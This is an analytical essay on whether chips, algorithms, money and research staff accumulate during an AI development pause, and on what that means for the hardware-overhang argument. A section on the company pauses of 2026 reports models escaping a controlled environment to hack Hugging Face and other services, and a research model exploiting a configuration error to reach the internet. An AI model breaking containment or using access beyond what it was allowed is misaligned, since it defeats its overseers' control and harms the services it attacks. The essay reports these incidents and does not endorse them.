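# Chip production and AI research labour during a pause, and what they mean for the overhang argument

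## What a pause would stop, and what an overhang is

A pause in AI development is a period in which some or all work on more capable AI systems stops, either by a company's choice or by government order. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of AI scientists signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asking AI companies to pause for six months. Supporters want time for researchers to learn to control AI systems and for governments to prepare for them. According to the overhang argument, a long-standing objection, chip factories keep producing and researchers keep finding better methods while developers wait. When the pause ends, developers use the accumulated chips and methods, and capability jumps. A jump may be more dangerous than steady progress because engineers and the public get less time with each new level of capability.

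The overhang argument assumes that chip production and AI research would largely continue while development is paused. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, gives the plainest version of this assumption, that a pause might slow the discovery of new methods very slightly and would not slow hardware at all. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* questions the assumption because AI developers are among the main buyers of the relevant chips. Whether it holds depends partly on which work a pause stops, and for whom.

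### The overhang and its components

An overhang is the gap, at the end of a pause, between the capability developers have and the capability they could quickly reach with the inputs they have accumulated. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar working definition, in which there is an overhang to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly raise capability if they wanted to and were allowed to. It proposes measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, which are factors of ten in the number of calculations used to train a model.

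The other AI Impacts post measures the gap from a different baseline, the capability the field would have reached without a pause. The two gaps are equal only if every input grew at its usual rate during the pause and developers lost nothing by pausing. If some inputs grew more slowly, developers could close only part of the gap to the no-pause trend.

The overhang argument depends largely on how quickly developers would catch up after a pause. AI Impacts contrasts two simplified models. In one, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and developers catch up to it once they may train again. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capability permanently two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where. It offers a thought experiment in which someone in 2018 used as much compute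 as OpenAI later used for its model GPT-4. The weaker the 2018 model would have been than GPT-4, the less developers can achieve by adding chips alone. Developers also learn from earlier training runs. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> calculations would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, and a pause would prevent that earlier run.

An overhang can cause a jump only if developers can use what they have accumulated all at once. They cannot do this if a government raises a ceiling on training step by step or never lifts it. Catch-up, meaning faster progress after a pause than there would have been at the same capability level without one, therefore requires both an overhang and either a fairly sudden end to the restriction or a way to evade it.

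Some people also use "overhang" in a different sense, for the gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the far smaller number needed to run a copy of it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and needs about eight to run. This kind of overhang concerns how many copies of an existing model the world's chips could run, and it exists with or without a pause.

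Five inputs can accumulate:

- Installed compute is the total working stock of AI chips in data centres, as distinct from the yearly output of new chips.
- Price-performance is the computing power a buyer gets per dollar of chip.
- Algorithms are the methods that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute.
- Money pays for chips, electricity and salaries.
- Staff are the researchers and engineers who turn the rest into a model.

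Chips and published methods remain available during a pause, though chips age. Money and staff are less certain to remain, because investors decide each year whether to put more in and employees decide whether to stay. Both decisions depend on progress. As AI Impacts points out, better models bring in revenue, attract investment and help a laboratory to recruit and keep researchers. A pause interrupts this feedback, which makes a full return to the old trend less likely than one would expect from the number of chips alone.

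### How far a pause reaches

The narrowest scope is a training cap, which forbids only training runs above a set size. Participants in the 2023 debate had in mind something like a ban on models that used more training compute than, say, GPT-4, with smaller models and new uses of existing ones either unrestricted or overseen by a regulator. A cap restricts none of the five inputs. Companies may buy chips, sell access to their models, hire, and test new methods on smaller runs. If they moved people from large runs to the search for better algorithms, the overhang would grow. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen on a large scale, because laboratories already have strong reasons to look for better algorithms, research labour does not transfer so easily, and some improvements only appear or help in larger models.

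A research halt goes further by stopping all research to raise capability, though existing models may still serve customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, includes a simple way to enforce one. The government would require each company to devote all its computing to inference (running trained models) for outside customers, and any chip without a customer would stand idle. The proposal lists two weaknesses of this rule. Companies could generate training data and keep it for later, and human engineers would go on making inference cheaper. The proposal sets no limit on how many chips a company may own, and a company with paying customers would still have some reason to buy more.

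Milder variants slow research without stopping it. Under another of the group's options, companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for raising capability. A further option would let companies use AI systems for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since those systems finished training. Because capability would keep rising under these rules, the overhang should be smaller than after a full pause.

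The broadest scope is a research halt with a limit on chips, which also restricts how many AI chips anyone may make or own. It is the only scope that directly affects installed compute. Astral Codex Ten's discussion of a total stop explains why such a limit might be wanted: as algorithms improve and computers get cheaper, a training run that once needed a guarded supercomputer may eventually fit on ordinary machines, so the restrictions have to tighten to keep up.

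The table shows what each rule does by its own terms, before buyers, investors and employees react to it.

| Input | Training cap | Research halt | Research halt with a limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Free to grow | Free to grow, but only for inference | Limited |
| Price-performance | Free to improve | Free to improve | Free to improve, unless the limit also covers new chip designs |
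| Algorithms | Research continues on smaller runs | Research stops, apart from work on cheaper inference | Research stops, apart from work on cheaper inference |
| Money | Revenue and investment continue | Revenue from existing models continues | Revenue continues, on a limited stock of chips |
| Staff | Free to continue most work | Free for safety, products or other jobs | Free for safety, products or other jobs |

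Allowing companies to buy chips during a pause doesn't by itself give them a reason to, though. Most of the dispute over the overhang is about how people would react to a pause, beyond what its rules require.

Those reactions also depend on who pauses. If one company stops, its rivals can buy the chips it does not want, and the main effect is that the company loses its lead. If one country stops, laboratories elsewhere gain, and AI Impacts leaves open whether American companies could escape a domestic rule by moving abroad. Chips could also move, which is why the participants in the 2023 debate paired a ban with export controls against countries that stayed out. Only a pause covering most countries with large AI industries could remove demand for training chips from the world market as a whole.

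Current proposals differ on this point as much as on scope. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed. Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace. He had already written in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

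### The supply chain and its growth

A rule about AI development binds the laboratories, which are at the end of a long supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip but does not own a factory to make it. A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, makes the processor on silicon wafers. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant combines the processor and memory into one component. Server makers build machines from these components, and data centres house, power and cool them. Cloud companies rent out the computing power, and AI laboratories use it to train and run models. Some firms do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, rents them out and trains models on them.

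A pause would therefore affect a foundry only through orders that customers cancel or never place. The size of the effect would depend on how much of each firm's business comes from AI. AI Impacts contrasts the market for jet engines with the market for AI chips. Builders of record-breaking cars make up effectively none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers would carry on without them. AI, however, is one of the major markets for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, and the only market for TPUs.

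Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026) that installed compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Computing power per dollar improves much more slowly. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Computing power therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year while cost grew twofold, so each dollar bought roughly a quarter more computing power each year.

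The two estimates cover different machines and years, so any combination of them is rough. On a logarithmic scale, improving price-performance (a factor of 1.26 a year) accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in installed compute (a factor of 3.3 a year). The rest comes from buyers spending more each year. If installed compute kept growing at its usual rate during a two-year pause, developers would end the pause with about 11 times as much of it. If only price-performance kept improving, a fixed budget would buy about 1.6 times as much. The size of a hardware overhang therefore depends mainly on whether customers keep increasing their spending while training is forbidden.

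### The company pauses of 2026

Several pauses took place in 2026, all voluntary. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, the company then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let workloads resume one at a time. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

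During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. The new safeguards also required compute. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, so a safety pause of this kind can leave a company needing more chips.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

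In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on 20 September, and that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, so at least some models kept running for security tests.

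A longer delay followed at Anthropic, which put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller internal research continued and would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*), while some technical staff moved to safety work. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

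Outsiders can verify little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It acknowledges that the company had disclosed, in its share prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might spend the time and compute on refining models it had already pretrained, in which case its chips would have stayed as busy as before.

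None of these episodes halted the whole field, and none came near a research halt even within one company. They were also very short for the hardware industry. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's installed compute rises by about 4% in 11 days and by about 15% in six weeks. Chipmakers had little reason to change their plans over interruptions of that length, so the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about how chipmakers would respond if training stopped for years.

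## The view that chips and know-how keep accumulating

The overhang argument took its best-known form in 2023, in response to the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used it to help explain why the organisers of that year's debate could find nobody to defend such a simple pause. He preferred gradual progress to a jump because developers can then find faults in fairly simple systems before they build much stronger ones. But he wrote in the same article that short, carefully designed pauses could make a good outcome a lot more likely.

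At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, installed compute rises by about 80% in six months, so a six-month pause would create a modest hardware overhang. The overhang argument is stronger against pauses that last for years.

A related concern about spare hardware is older than the letter. For about a decade, some people worried about AI had argued for advancing as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems would always need nearly all the world's computers to run and no single breakthrough could release thousands of fast copies at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this strategy suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

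Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would backfire. She thought governments would struggle to include hardware in a ban because gamers and scientists also use graphics processors. She expected price-performance to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, which would multiply it by 16 after ten years and by 256 after twenty. Some of that gain would raise capability during the pause. An existing model gives better answers when it can produce many ideas, compare them and check its own work, and cheaper chips make this affordable.

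Belrose accepted that governments could shrink the jump by lifting a pause in stages, but she doubted they would manage it. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected AI progress in countries outside the pause to limit how long it could last, because political pressure to lift the restrictions would build as those countries caught up. A government under such pressure is unlikely to keep to a slow schedule.

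Matthew Barnett, another participant, used the same premise to argue that a pause might never end. The longer it lasted, the larger the jump people would expect when it ended, and the less willing any government would be to allow that jump. Governments might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it extremely slowly. The pause would also become harder to enforce. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware elevenfold, prices could return to their old level within about a decade. Barnett therefore expected a long pause either to collapse and release the overhang, or to require increasingly harsh international enforcement.

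### An estimate of a 32,000-fold jump

In an online exchange about overhang risk, one commenter tried to calculate the jump after a three-year training cap. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- Hardware. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the earlier 3090 at running AI models. The commenter assumed three more generations in three years with similar gains, so that the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing.
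- Algorithms. These had improved faster than hardware in the past, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64.
- Spending. The largest training runs had been growing threefold a year. The commenter assumed that the sum developers were willing to spend on one run would double each year, which gives a factor of 8.

The product is 32,768, so a developer's largest run after the pause would be equivalent to one about that many times as large as its last run before the pause.

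The hardware factor is far too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take at least six years. The speed of one card on one kind of task is also a poor guide to performance per dollar across a data centre. For leading AI supercomputers, performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.26 a year, which compounds to 2 over three years, compared with 2.3 at Belrose's rate.

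For algorithms, the commenter's figure is closer to the evidence. Barnett cited a very uncertain estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, which is a factor of 16 in three years. A rougher check gives the same answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about half of all AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If the other half came from compute, and compute grew 2.5-fold a year as it did in the leading supercomputers, algorithms also contributed about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold in three years. A factor of 64 would need fourfold progress every year.

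The spending factor matches the record. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled each year, which is the rate the commenter chose.

| Factor over three years | Commenter's figure | At measured rates | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 64 | 2 | Chip designers' research |
| Algorithms | 64 | 16 | AI research on smaller runs |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 8 | Buyers doubling their outlay each year |
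| Product | 32,768 | 256 | All of these |

Multiplied together, the hardware and spending factors imply 512 times as much compute for the largest run, which can be checked against growth in the world's total stock of chips. At its recent rate, installed compute grows 36-fold in three years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario, projected 2.25-fold annual growth up to December 2027, a rate that would give only 11-fold growth in three years. Neither figure includes a pause. To reach 512 times, a developer would need a much larger share of the world's chips than it had before.

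Even so, a factor of 256 is large compared with the difference in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which the commenter put at less than 64-fold. The corrected estimate therefore still supports the argument, provided nobody's behaviour changes during the pause.

The spending factor depends entirely on the pause leaving demand unchanged. The amount companies are willing to pay for a training run would have to double each year, even while the law forbids such runs. The commenter expected this, reasoning that the economic value of language models would become more obvious with time and that the largest developers would therefore want bigger runs once they were allowed.

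A fall in demand would have less effect on progress in hardware per dollar, at least for a while. Chip designers fund research from sales, but another participant in the exchange pointed out that existing commitments would delay any cuts by a few years. A doubling over three years is therefore the safest assumption among the factors.

Researchers dispute how far algorithmic progress depends on demand for chips. Sceptics quoted by Alexander argue that researchers need compute to find out which new methods work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Since compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025,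 they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If they are right, developers who stopped adding compute would also find better algorithms more slowly, so the factor of 16 also assumes continued demand for chips.

If buyers kept their spending flat while research continued at its old pace, the product would fall from 256 to 32. If research to raise capability also stopped, it would fall to about 2. The range is so wide that the estimate is of little use for predicting the size of a jump unless we know how buyers and researchers would respond.

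Spending on training could jump suddenly after a pause only if companies had spent heavily on data centres during it. They could turn machines built to serve customers over to training soon after the pause ended. Without those machines, extra money would take years to become a larger run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives examples of how long construction takes. Meta expects its Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, planned to take two years to bring its campus in Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts. A significant upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years.

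### The argument in 2026

By 2026 several people who favoured some kind of slowdown were describing the overhang as a danger to plan for. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch AI far more capable than humans. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is an overhang of hardware and algorithms, which he expects to cause explosive advances once the pause ends. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

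Bostrom gives no probability or size for this overhang, but the pause he prefers would leave little time for one to grow. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he thinks safety researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to examine. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that, so the best pause often lasts months or a small number of years. In these models, waiting lowers the risk from the AI system itself. If an overhang raised that risk with each year of delay, the best pause would be even shorter.

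The AI Futures Project, which proposes both national and international slowdowns, sees the overhang mainly as a problem for international agreements. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a national pause could last only about that long. An agreement that included China could last years or decades. During that time, a large amount of compute might not be used to raise capability, and the project warns that this "dry tinder" could cause a very fast takeoff (a rapid rise to far greater capability) once the agreement dissolved.

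The research organisation Forethought developed that warning into an objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a response to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Both groups fear a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, those algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, and the cycle speeds up without needing new chips. Under the agreement, the governments hold back software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Forethought asks what happens if the agreement then fails.

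Its calculation uses the scenario's figures, in which compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly afterwards. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore be 25 times faster in 2033, taking two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking perhaps a single day.

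These speeds depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If the stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate since 2022, instead of fivefold, it would be 36 times as large after three years. The same rule would then make the explosion about 12 times faster instead of 25. If the stock stayed flat, chips would not make the explosion any faster. The rule comes from modelling, as nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

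Algorithms accumulate as well. Under the plan, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country or company that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once.

A long pause would also increase the number of projects able to start an intelligence explosion. If every owner's share of the world's compute stayed the same, a company with 1% as much compute as the leader in 2030 would have, by 2033, as much as the leader had when the agreement began. Forethought argues that this makes the pause unstable, because one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that feared such a project would be tempted to act before its rivals did.

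How much the objection matters depends on what would have happened without a pause. If an intelligence explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. Forethought contrasts this with a world where the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion. In that world, years of accumulated chips could remove the shortage and make an explosion possible. Doubts about software-driven explosions therefore do not fully answer Forethought, because the more AI research depends on compute, the more a developer could gain from a large stock of chips previously unavailable for research.

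An earlier version of this idea appeared in the 2023 debate. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs that developers use up at different rates. It finds that if advanced AI is close, pausing software improvements can greatly raise the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because developers could run more AI researchers when the takeoff began.

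Forethought remains sympathetic to the plan overall, and the AI Futures Project had already included measures against the danger. They disagree about which inputs a slowdown should hold back. Neither treats the overhang as a decisive reason to keep developing AI at full speed.

### What has to be true for inputs to accumulate

A reader of AI Impacts' survey of overhangs in other technologies suggested why AI might differ. In most fields the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so little accumulates while that research is stopped. In AI, the reader wrote there, the bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The price of computing power has long been falling for reasons unrelated to language models, and this is the best reason to expect some hardware overhang after any long pause.

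For the stock of chips to grow as well, someone has to buy them. The commenter behind the 32,000-fold estimate thought it implausible that a few laboratories' training runs drive all demand. Gamers paid for graphics processors before AI companies did, and people would want more inference from existing models even if nobody trained larger ones. Another participant argued that production capacity and expertise limit hardware progress more than demand does. If so, and if chipmakers have more orders than they can fill, a pause would first shrink the backlog, and output would fall only if cancelled orders exceeded that backlog. A third suggested that a training cap could attract new investors, because newcomers could catch up while the leaders stood still and then compete on more equal terms when the cap ended.

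The plan that Forethought criticises depends less on such buyers. It slows software progress but lets capability rise through more compute, so developers still have a direct reason to buy chips. Its growth figures describe what an agreement would permit and encourage, not what the market would do under a ban on training.

The overhang argument also requires that accumulated hardware still work when the pause ends. This matters less if purchases continue at their usual rate, because with installed compute growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the stock at any time is less than a year old, even if no old chips are retired. If purchases fell sharply, most of the stock would soon be several years old, and the overhang would depend on how long chips last.

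Finally, the overhang argument requires someone to keep finding better methods during the pause. A training cap would leave most of this work legal, and the commenter noted that hobbyists trying to run models on their own machines had produced many of the efficiency gains. Another participant doubted that a pause would discourage people from entering the field unless it had lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. A research halt would leave only work on cheaper inference, research in countries that stayed out, and illegal projects. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to such countries or work remotely for laboratories there, and illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad. Their discoveries would add to the overhang only if developers elsewhere could learn of them, and people running secret projects would have good reason not to publish.

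## The view that a pause reduces every input

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and posted in 2024, argues that demand from AI laboratories drives much of the growth in chips, methods and staff. If a pause reduces that demand, every input grows more slowly, and developers have less to catch up with when the pause ends. The commenter who calculated a 32,000-fold jump was replying to this essay, which rejects the assumption behind the calculation.

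The essay first distinguishes two uses of the overhang argument. Some people use it to claim only that a pause would help less than it first appears to. Others claim that a pause would do more harm than good, which requires two premises. The first is that safety researchers will make most of their progress by studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that capability would rebound so fast after a pause that, by the time developers reached any given level, researchers would have learned less than they would have without a pause. The essay disputes only the second premise.

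The author also puts the burden of proof on people who think a pause would do net harm, because delay is the direct effect of a pause and the overhang is a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but the author would not assume so before examining the details.

### From lost orders to slow catch-up

The essay names hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure as three inputs to AI progress. Infrastructure includes software for running large training jobs and many very able people working on the same problem in one place. Laboratories barred from training larger models want less of all three inputs. Chip designers then spend less on research, and manufacturers invest less in new capacity and make fewer chips. Investors put less money into AI research and infrastructure, and fewer people enter the field.

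The author compares a pause with a world without one, so inputs could still grow during the pause. But even moderate reductions matter when they affect every input, because the inputs multiply. In the corrected three-year estimate, hardware per dollar, algorithms and spending contributed factors of 2, 16 and 8, which multiply to 256. If spending alone grew at half its usual exponential rate, the product would still be about 90. If all three grew at half their usual rates, it would be 16. The author makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back a single input and everything else continued at full speed.

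Developers could not restore all the inputs at once when the pause ended. Many of these inputs have what the author calls "serial dependency trees", meaning that some steps must wait for others. The author therefore expects developers to need nearly as long to work through large parts of an overhang as they would have needed without a pause.

The essay gives no worked example, but chip supply is one. A manufacturer has to expand its factory before it can make many more chips, and a laboratory needs those chips and a data centre to house them before it can start a larger run. Some of this work can overlap, but a factory upgrade takes about two years and a very large data centre takes two to five, so a developer that came out of a pause without spare hardware would wait years to get it.

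The need for skilled staff could lengthen the wait. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a shortage of qualified people limits how fast the industry can expand manufacturing. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to supply enough chips for more than 10<sup>36</sup> calculations in total by 2034, though they still find a large expansion plausible. If chipmakers cut jobs during a pause, they would have to recruit and train people again before growing at their old rate.

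However, rebuilding in sequence slows catch-up only where an input has declined. If cloud companies kept building data centres to serve existing models, much of the sequence would already be complete when the pause ended.

The author's main evidence that a pause would not remove the bottlenecks is the chip shortage of 2023. The commenter thought a shortage supported the opposite conclusion, since developers short of chips would gain most from a pause that let chips accumulate. The author replied that chipmakers had been cautious even during a boom, so they might invest still less if their largest customers suddenly wanted far fewer chips. The commenter offered two other explanations for the shortage: physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, and Nvidia's lack of much competition, which meant it could raise its profits by making fewer chips than customers wanted. Neither implies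 that chipmakers would cut back during a pause. The shortage is consistent with all three explanations, and past downturns in the chip industry are better evidence of how manufacturers behave when orders fall.

In a later discussion, another opponent of the overhang argument pointed out that AI progress had greatly accelerated chip manufacturing. The essay's author saw this as support for the essay and added that new data centres had prompted attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants nearby. These developments support the first step in the essay's argument, because they show that supply responds to demand from AI companies. They are weaker evidence about what happens when demand falls, because a factory built during a boom is still there when the boom ends, and its owner may prefer to keep it running.

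### Whether a training cap would slow algorithms

Algorithms are the hardest of the three inputs to slow with a cap on large training runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate), studied how much compute researchers need to find better methods. He catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the calculations in the original paper's experiments. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

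Most of these experiments were small by the standards of a frontier model. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip.

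These limits are far stricter than the training caps people usually propose, but the experiments are getting larger. Excluding experiments that used negligible compute, the amount they used grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median experiment would need 10<sup>24</sup> calculations by 2028. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a cap at that level would still allow about 20 times the compute the median experiment would need.

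The true requirements may be higher. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and researchers often need much larger runs to confirm that a method works at scale. Barnett's catalogue also omits unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after pretraining. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to use smaller experiments, so counting the methods above a limit exaggerates what the limit would prevent.

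Barnett's study is about what researchers could do under a cap, while the essay's prediction is about what investors would pay for. They can both be right, because most research on algorithms would still be possible under a cap but would slow if companies saw less reason to fund it.

A cap might even improve some methods. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, the AI Impacts post by Zach Stein-Perlman, suggested that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for different improvements than those who expect no more. Under a fixed limit, they might find fundamentally more efficient techniques, some of which might also work at a larger scale once the limit ended. One piece of the commenter's evidence was that developers had moved only gradually to lower numerical precision (storing numbers with fewer digits), although small experiments could have shown earlier that this worked.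 Stein-Perlman doubted that laboratories were neglecting such techniques, but he was unsure and said that contrary opinions from people at the major laboratories would change his mind.

### What developers learn and earn along the way

The essay is mostly about inputs that other people supply, such as chips and money. Stein-Perlman's post adds a different reason to expect only partial catch-up, which is that AI progress itself produces some of what developers need for further progress.

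One such product is the experience developers gain from successively larger training runs, which a cap interrupts. Stein-Perlman does not know how much that experience is worth. He describes two extremes for a developer that suddenly has far more money. At one, it can turn the money into compute, and capability depends on compute alone. At the other, spending more on a run much larger than any earlier one gains almost nothing. He thinks the truth is between them.

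Developers also have a financial reason to proceed in steps. Epoch AI explains that a company could increase its compute tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue, which costs much less than a thousandfold increase that proves wasteful. This caution would do little to slow catch-up after a fairly short pause. At the measured rates, three years of growth in spending and in hardware per dollar would multiply the compute of the largest run by 16, little more than one such step. After a ten-year pause, it could slow catch-up a great deal.

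Stein-Perlman also lists several ways that models in use contribute to progress. Better models bring revenue and recruits, AI tools speed up research, and chatbots collect data on language and on how people use them. Frightening new capabilities can also slow progress, if they make developers reluctant to continue or lead governments to intervene. He judges that progress speeds up further progress overall, so a laboratory that pauses loses this feedback as well as the time.

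The size of the loss depends on the scope of the pause. Under a training cap or a research halt, companies with customers for their existing models would lose only the extra revenue, data and recruits that better models would have brought. Stein-Perlman distinguishes a ban on training from a ban on release alone. If developers could train new models but not release them, they would keep learning how to build stronger ones, so their know-how would be much closer to the no-pause trend.

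He calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI progress would always create an overhang. Some ways of slowing it, such as limiting the spread of ideas or raising the cost of compute, clearly do not. He advises governments that impose a ceiling on training to plan from the start what will follow it. They could, for example, raise the ceiling gradually or replace it with safety evaluations and audits of training runs. Without such a plan, the ceiling might end suddenly because a court struck it down or a foreign advance alarmed the government.

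### When an overhang costs safety time

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would often leave safety researchers better off than no pause, even if developers did catch up to some extent.

The author imagines capability as a ten-point scale. Without a pause, developers gain one point in each period. With a pause, they stay at zero for nine periods and then gain all ten points in the last one. Steady progress looks better because researchers spend time with each new level. But the comparison assumes that danger starts at ten points, when it might start at seven or two. It also assumes that developers would gain the full ten points at the end, and that work on weaker, harmless models teaches researchers something that still applies to dangerous ones.

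The rest of the argument is about how long the final stretch before superhuman AI lasts. People who value time with advanced models usually expect it to be short even without a pause, perhaps a couple of years. An overhang can take away much of that time only if developers use it up in months, or a year at most. If that took two years, researchers would have as much time with advanced models as they would have had without a pause, plus the years of the pause itself. The author expects the inputs to run down and recover in sequence, so a catch-up of a few months seems unlikely.

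Suppose the author is wrong about the speed, and a three-year pause shortens the last stretch from 24 months to 6. Researchers gain 36 months with today's models and lose 18 months with much stronger ones. The pause still helps them on balance unless they learn more than twice as much per month with the stronger models. That could easily be the case if Bostrom is right that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the real system. So the argument depends heavily on how valuable advanced models are for safety research, which is the premise the author set aside.

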